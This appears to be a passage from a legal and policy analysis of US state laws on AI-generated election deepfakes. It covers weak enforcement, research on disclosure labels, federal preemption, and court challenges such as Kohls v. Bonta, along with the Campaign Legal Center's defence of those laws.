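Enforcement seems to have been rare. Hermani (2026) reports in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?* that by July 2026, more than two years after Michigan's law took effect, candidates for governor were running AI ads freely, but those ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint. Washington State does not enforce its law. Its Public Disclosure Commission (2024) wrote rules for the law but said it would not investigate complaints, so a candidate has to hire a lawyer and sue.

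A lack of cases could mean that campaigns are complying. CLC cites Mike Braun's belated label in Indiana as an example. Some Michigan candidates have complied mockingly. In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, released an AI video of himself driving a tractor towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground. At the end, an AI version of the state's Democratic attorney general recited the disclaimer. This almost certainly made clear to viewers that the video was AI-generated, but a spoken notice at the end would not satisfy the statute on its own, because Michigan requires readable text throughout a video.

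National figures are less encouraging. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 164 ads made or enhanced with AI in that election cycle, with nearly $80 million spent on them. About seven in ten did not disclose the use of AI. Many of these may have been legal, because the count includes harmless uses of AI and covers states with no deepfake law. Still, the figure suggests that disclosure has not become normal practice.

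Candidates began to use the laws more aggressively that autumn. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reported that Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint in September against Dan Patrick, the Republican incumbent. Patrick's campaign had run AI ads that showed Goodwin at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". It later removed the ads and called the video "obvious parody".

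The Texas complaint shows that whether a law applies can depend on how its time window is counted. The law applies within 30 days of an election, and Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. This makes practical sense, since a fake can mislead early voters just as easily, but the statute refers only to "an election", and courts usually read criminal laws narrowly.

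Elsewhere, candidates have sent warning letters. Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, sent one to Representative Derrick Van Orden over an AI video on X that seemed to show her promising corruption and free healthcare for illegal immigrants. Van Orden replied with an AI video of a duck shouting "cease and desist." Wisconsin has a disclaimer law, but according to CLC it covers only paid communications, so it would not apply to an ordinary post on X.

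In October 2026, a deepfake ad about a Colorado state senator led to a court case that CBS News described as precedent-setting in *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case*. A month earlier, a political committee accused of breaking Montana's law had won in federal court, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Colorado's disclosure requirements are among the most demanding. According to MultiState, the file's metadata must contain the disclaimer, the tool used to make the deepfake, and the date and time it was created.

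### What labels do to viewers

Even a disclaimer law that everyone obeyed would help only if its labels changed what viewers believe. The Kansas Press Association described two experiments, published in 2025, that tested warning labels on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. People who saw the labels were less likely to believe the claims in the posts. But labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to reduce people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with the posts.

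The first finding supports Potter's view that a disclaimer puts viewers on notice. The second is a problem for laws like Florida's, which prescribes a sentence about how the content was made. Michigan's suggested wording, that the media "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", may work better because it gives viewers much more information. However, the experiments used social media posts and did not test Michigan's wording in a campaign ad.

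Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In another study, people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate. A campaign that discloses a harmless use of AI could therefore lose credibility, while a rival that ignores the law does not. This gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off, particularly where the state rarely enforces the rule.

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that AI ads can be effective even when viewers know they are fake. A disclaimer can correct a false belief about whether an event happened, but it may do little to change the impression the images leave.

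### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could pass a law that preempts, or overrides, much of this patchwork. In May 2025 a House committee took up a budget proposal that would have stopped states from enacting or enforcing many AI rules for ten years. Public Citizen warned that this would undo the states' work on election deepfakes. The provision did not become law, and states kept passing deepfake bills. A year later Public Citizen said that the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress were still pursuing preemption without offering meaningful federal protections in return. House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power.

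The effect of preemption would depend on how Congress defined the state laws it displaced. If it targeted AI regulation, the Michigan and Florida deepfake rules would be most at risk, because they apply only to AI-made content. California could also lose its fallback, an AI Transparency Act that partly took effect in August 2026 and requires disclosure of AI-generated images in general. Texas's offence would be more likely to survive, because the legislature wrote it in 2019 without mentioning AI.

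## The court challenges and the Campaign Legal Center's defence

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", put a fake Kamala Harris campaign ad on X and YouTube. The ad used a clone of Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire" and say she had spent four years learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet". The title included the word "PARODY". Elon Musk shared the video that day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one should be illegal.

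Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes on 17 September. AB 2839, which the Campaign Legal Center (CLC) had supported in April, applied to people who distribute deepfakes, and AB 2655 applied to the platforms that host them. Kohls sued the same day.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes AB 2839 as a response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes. That can be only partly true, because the bill was before an Assembly committee more than three months before he posted the Harris video. But the video may have affected the final text. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, legislators worked with Newsom's office to replace an exemption for satire with a labelling requirement.

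The final version of AB 2839 prohibited anyone from knowingly distributing, with malice, a realistic digital fake of a candidate that was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of officials and voting equipment that were likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue the person who distributed it for damages, even if that person had only reposted it. Satirists could avoid liability with a label, but on a video the label had to stay up throughout, in type at least as large as any other text on screen, and a label that size would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

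### The injunction of October 2024

On 2 October 2024, 15 days after AB 2839 took effect, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of it, calling the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He left in force only a disclosure rule for audio recordings, which he thought reasonable on its face. It required a spoken disclosure at the beginning and end of a recording and at intervals of no more than two minutes. The rule belonged to a provision on candidates who make fakes of themselves, so keeping it preserved almost none of the ban.

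Mendez wrote that labelling requirements could be constitutional if they were narrow enough. California did not appeal, and other plaintiffs joined the case, including the satirical website the Babylon Bee. Both sides then asked for a final ruling without a trial.

CLC filed its amicus brief on 6 June 2025, in support of California. The brief defended only AB 2839, though CLC noted that AB 2655 served similar interests. The brief was more cautious than the April 2024 letter, which had called the bill narrowly tailored. CLC now conceded that parts of the law "may benefit from further refinement". The only part it specified, in a footnote, was the size of the label.

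Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. He cited an amicus brief from the Electronic Privacy Information Center but not CLC's, though he did answer several arguments that both California and CLC had made.

### Agreement among states and the interest in informed voters

CLC began with its survey of deepfake laws in more than 20 other states. It argued that courts should respect a judgment so many states share, and cited *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision. The citation was awkward because the Court, while respecting the states' shared view that polling places need some protection from campaigning, struck down Minnesota's ban on political clothing there because its scope was too unclear. Mendez cited the same decision against AB 2839.

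The survey had another drawback. It showed that states agree about the problem, which Mendez did not dispute, but also that many of them allow a deepfake if it carries a label. A judge could have used the labelling laws in CLC's footnotes as examples of less restrictive alternatives to California's ban.

CLC's main legal argument relied on the government's "informational interest" in voters having what they need to judge election messages. Courts have long accepted this interest as a ground for campaign disclosure laws. CLC argued that it supports bans as well as disclaimer requirements, because voters cannot use campaign ads to assess candidates if they cannot trust that the candidates really said what they appear to say. It added that without such laws, candidates would also find it harder to get their own messages across.

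Mendez agreed with California that it had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes, and he gave the New Hampshire robocall as an example of the danger. He also accepted evidence that deepfakes can confuse people and lead some not to vote.

But the informational interest is a better argument for labels than for bans, since a label gives voters more information while a ban removes a message. Most of the campaign cases CLC cited for this interest concerned disclosure. An exception was *Burson v. Freeman*, in which the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning near polling places. That ban covered a small area on election day and treated all candidates alike, so the case is a weak precedent for a statewide ban that lasts for months.

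Potter's older argument, that nobody has a right to defraud voters, did worse. Mendez held that AB 2839 went beyond fraud because it did not require anyone to have relied on the fake or suffered actual injury. Ari Cohn had made the same objection to Potter's proposals at the 2023 Senate hearing.

### Less restrictive means and counterspeech

California accepted that at least strict scrutiny applied to the ban, so it had to prove that no less restrictive measure would work. The state lost on that point. CLC had called the ban "a proportionate response" but did not discuss the alternatives.

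Mendez listed several alternatives to California's law. People can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. California could write a narrower law against false speech that actually causes voter intimidation or interference, or against lies about when, where and how to vote. It could allow only injured candidates to sue. It could also pay for public education about AI, or rely on counterspeech, which means answering false speech with more speech.

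The two sides' experts disagreed about counterspeech. California's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and that false content spreads too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and to X's chatbot, Grok. Mendez concluded that the state had not shown such methods would fail.

Counterspeech was probably an adequate answer to Kohls's video, which appeared more than three months before the election and which the governor of California publicly attacked within two days. It is much less useful against a fake that arrives on the last weekend, or one delivered by phone, where nobody can attach a Community Note. Mendez's 2024 order quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's defence of counterspeech, but that defence applies "if there be time" to expose the falsehood, and there may not be enough time two days before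 a primary.

AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election, and most of that period leaves time to reply to a deepfake. A ban limited to the last few days, or to false instructions about voting, would be much easier to defend and could still cover a call like the one in New Hampshire.

### The label on satire

CLC had a stronger argument on disclaimers. It argued that they deserve exacting scrutiny, the milder test that courts apply to campaign disclosure rules, and relied on *No on E v. Chiu*. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld in that case a San Francisco rule that made campaign ads name their sponsor and its top donors. The disclaimer would have taken up 35 per cent of one group's printed ad. CLC suggested that if AB 2839's label was too large, Mendez could interpret the law as limiting the label to a certain share of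 the ad.

Mendez declined, holding that laws that compel speech face strict scrutiny even when their purpose is transparency. He wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke", and held that satire is a creative activity quite unlike campaign finance.

CLC told Mendez that no court had treated an informational disclaimer on electoral ads as unconstitutional compelled speech. But Mendez had already held, in October 2024, that AB 2839's label on satire was unconstitutional compelled speech. CLC's statement is true only if Kohls's video was not really an electoral ad, and in that case decisions about electoral ads do less to justify labelling it.

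Mendez never mentioned *No on E*, although Ninth Circuit decisions bind him. The cases he cited concerned notices in pregnancy clinics, statements by professional fundraisers, reports by social media companies and health warnings on soft-drink ads, and none was about campaign ads. He could have distinguished *No on E* on the ground that a donor's name tells viewers something they cannot see for themselves, while AB 2839 made comedians label their parodies as parody. This distinction would protect Kohls, but it would do little to protect a political committee that runs a realistic fake as a serious attack ad.

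The ruling also offers some support for a general labelling law. California suggested saving the satire label by dropping the rule on type size. Mendez answered that the state would then require labels on jokes but not on fakes made to deceive. He had spared the audio rule in 2024 but now rejected it for a similar reason, because it applied only to candidates who depict themselves. A law that required the same modest label on all deceptive fakes would avoid both objections.

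### Striking down the whole law

CLC argued that the facial challenge should fail even if parts of AB 2839 were flawed, because the law had a "plainly legitimate sweep". Courts normally strike down a whole speech law only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Mendez agreed that AB 2839 could lawfully reach some speech, such as defamation. But he held that it discriminated by viewpoint every time it applied, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.

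Legislators often add a harm requirement to keep a deepfake law narrow, as Michigan did, but on Mendez's reasoning that requirement makes the law discriminatory. Without it, the law also covers flattering fakes, and the case for regulating those is much weaker. Neil Chilson had raised a version of this problem at the Senate hearing.

Mendez also found the law too vague, an issue CLC's brief did not address. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so nobody can reliably predict whether it will harm the candidate's chances. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris parody.

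The order that followed is narrower than the opinion. It bars California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, another plaintiff who makes political humour. It does not protect other speakers or stop private citizens from suing under the law. A new suit would probably face the same constitutional problems, but Mendez's ruling does not bind other judges.

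### The platform law and Section 230

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. The law required platforms with at least a million users in California to let users report deepfakes, to respond within 36 hours, and to remove or label whatever the law covered. Candidates and officials, among others, could ask a court to enforce these duties. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) reports that the district court counted at least 866 candidates covered in the 2026 cycle, and that there could be several hundred thousand elected officials across the country.

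On 20 August 2025 Mendez ruled that Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, overrides AB 2655. He reasoned that Section 230 forbids treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, and that deciding whether to remove or label a post is an ordinary part of publishing. He held that the reporting duty also conflicted with a part of Section 230 that protects platforms when they provide tools for blocking content. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

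California appealed on 19 September 2025, in case No. 25-6138. It argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because the law gives them no choice about what to remove. It also says that platforms do not have to monitor posts, only to obey the law once someone reports a post. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's choice, and that any state could escape Section 230 if a general duty to obey the law were enough. X Corp. has the stronger argument, because the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly treated decisions to remove or keep users' posts as protected publishing.

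Cohn, now at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, wrote the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). He argues that California's position defeats itself because the state can avoid Section 230 only by admitting that it overrides a platform's editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects. Two press groups, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and the First Amendment Coalition, also support the plaintiffs in their *Amici Curiae Brief of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (2026).

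The appeal may not settle the free speech question, because the judges could decide it on Section 230 alone. X Corp. relies only on that ground, while Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) asks the Ninth Circuit to rule on the First Amendment as well. The issues in both briefs concern only AB 2655, so a victory for California would not by itself revive AB 2839. The plaintiffs filed their briefs in March 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December.

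### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

In September 2024 Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, joined by Mary Franson, a state representative. The ban makes no exception for labelled deepfakes. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law in *Kohls v. Ellison*, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The judge found that Kohls lacked standing, or the legal right to bring the case, because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe and his videos were labelled parodies. Franson had waited more than a year after the law passed, which the judge found too long for someone claiming to need urgent protection.

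In its California brief, CLC quoted the judge's remarks from this decision on how technology helps people spread false political speech convincingly. The remarks support CLC's account of the problem, but the decision does not support a ban. Kohls did better in California partly because AB 2839 expressly required labels on satire, and because the state had conceded that a voter might believe the Harris video was real.

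X Corp. separately challenged Minnesota's law in *X Corp. v. Ellison*, on First Amendment and Section 230 grounds. Both Minnesota cases were pending when CLC filed its brief in June 2025. Axios reported that the law was still in effect in August 2026. No court had ruled it constitutional by then.

Texas's ban on deepfake videos also remains in force, but the state's highest criminal court struck down another part of the same section in September 2024, as Campaign Legal Center acknowledged in a footnote. That part made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign communication in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. The offence had nothing to do with AI, but like a deepfake ban, it punished a particular form of political deception.

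On 30 January 2026, a federal court ruled for the Babylon Bee on the merits in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* and permanently blocked Hawaii's law. Alliance Defending Freedom cites the decision in the part of its Ninth Circuit brief about less restrictive alternatives, which suggests that Hawaii lost on much the same ground as California. But Hawaii's was a disclosure law, and the court blocked it even though it allowed deepfakes that carried labels.

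The Montana case tests CLC's argument more directly, because Montana's law requires a disclaimer. Hansen reported in September 2026 that Judge Susan Watters had ruled on First Amendment grounds for the political action committee accused of breaking the law. The order probably protects only that committee, because in 2025 the Supreme Court restricted judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case.

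Watters's order is potentially worse for CLC than Mendez's ruling. Mendez could reject the comparison with campaign finance because the people before him were satirists. The Montana case involved a political committee, the kind of speaker that campaign disclosure laws were written for, and Montana is also in the Ninth Circuit, where *No on E* applies. If CLC is right that a deepfake disclaimer is an ordinary election disclosure, its argument should have worked in Montana.

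One explanation is that a deepfake disclaimer, unlike a sponsor's name, interferes with the message by telling viewers not to believe what they see. These laws also apply only to certain content and punish people who leave the label off, so a judge can see them as bans with an exception for labelled speech and therefore apply strict scrutiny.

Labels are less restrictive than bans, so a disclaimer law should be easier to defend than a law like Minnesota's. But CLC's argument that courts should apply the milder test to such labels has not yet succeeded in any of these cases. An appeal from Montana would give the Ninth Circuit a much clearer chance to decide that question than the pending California case.
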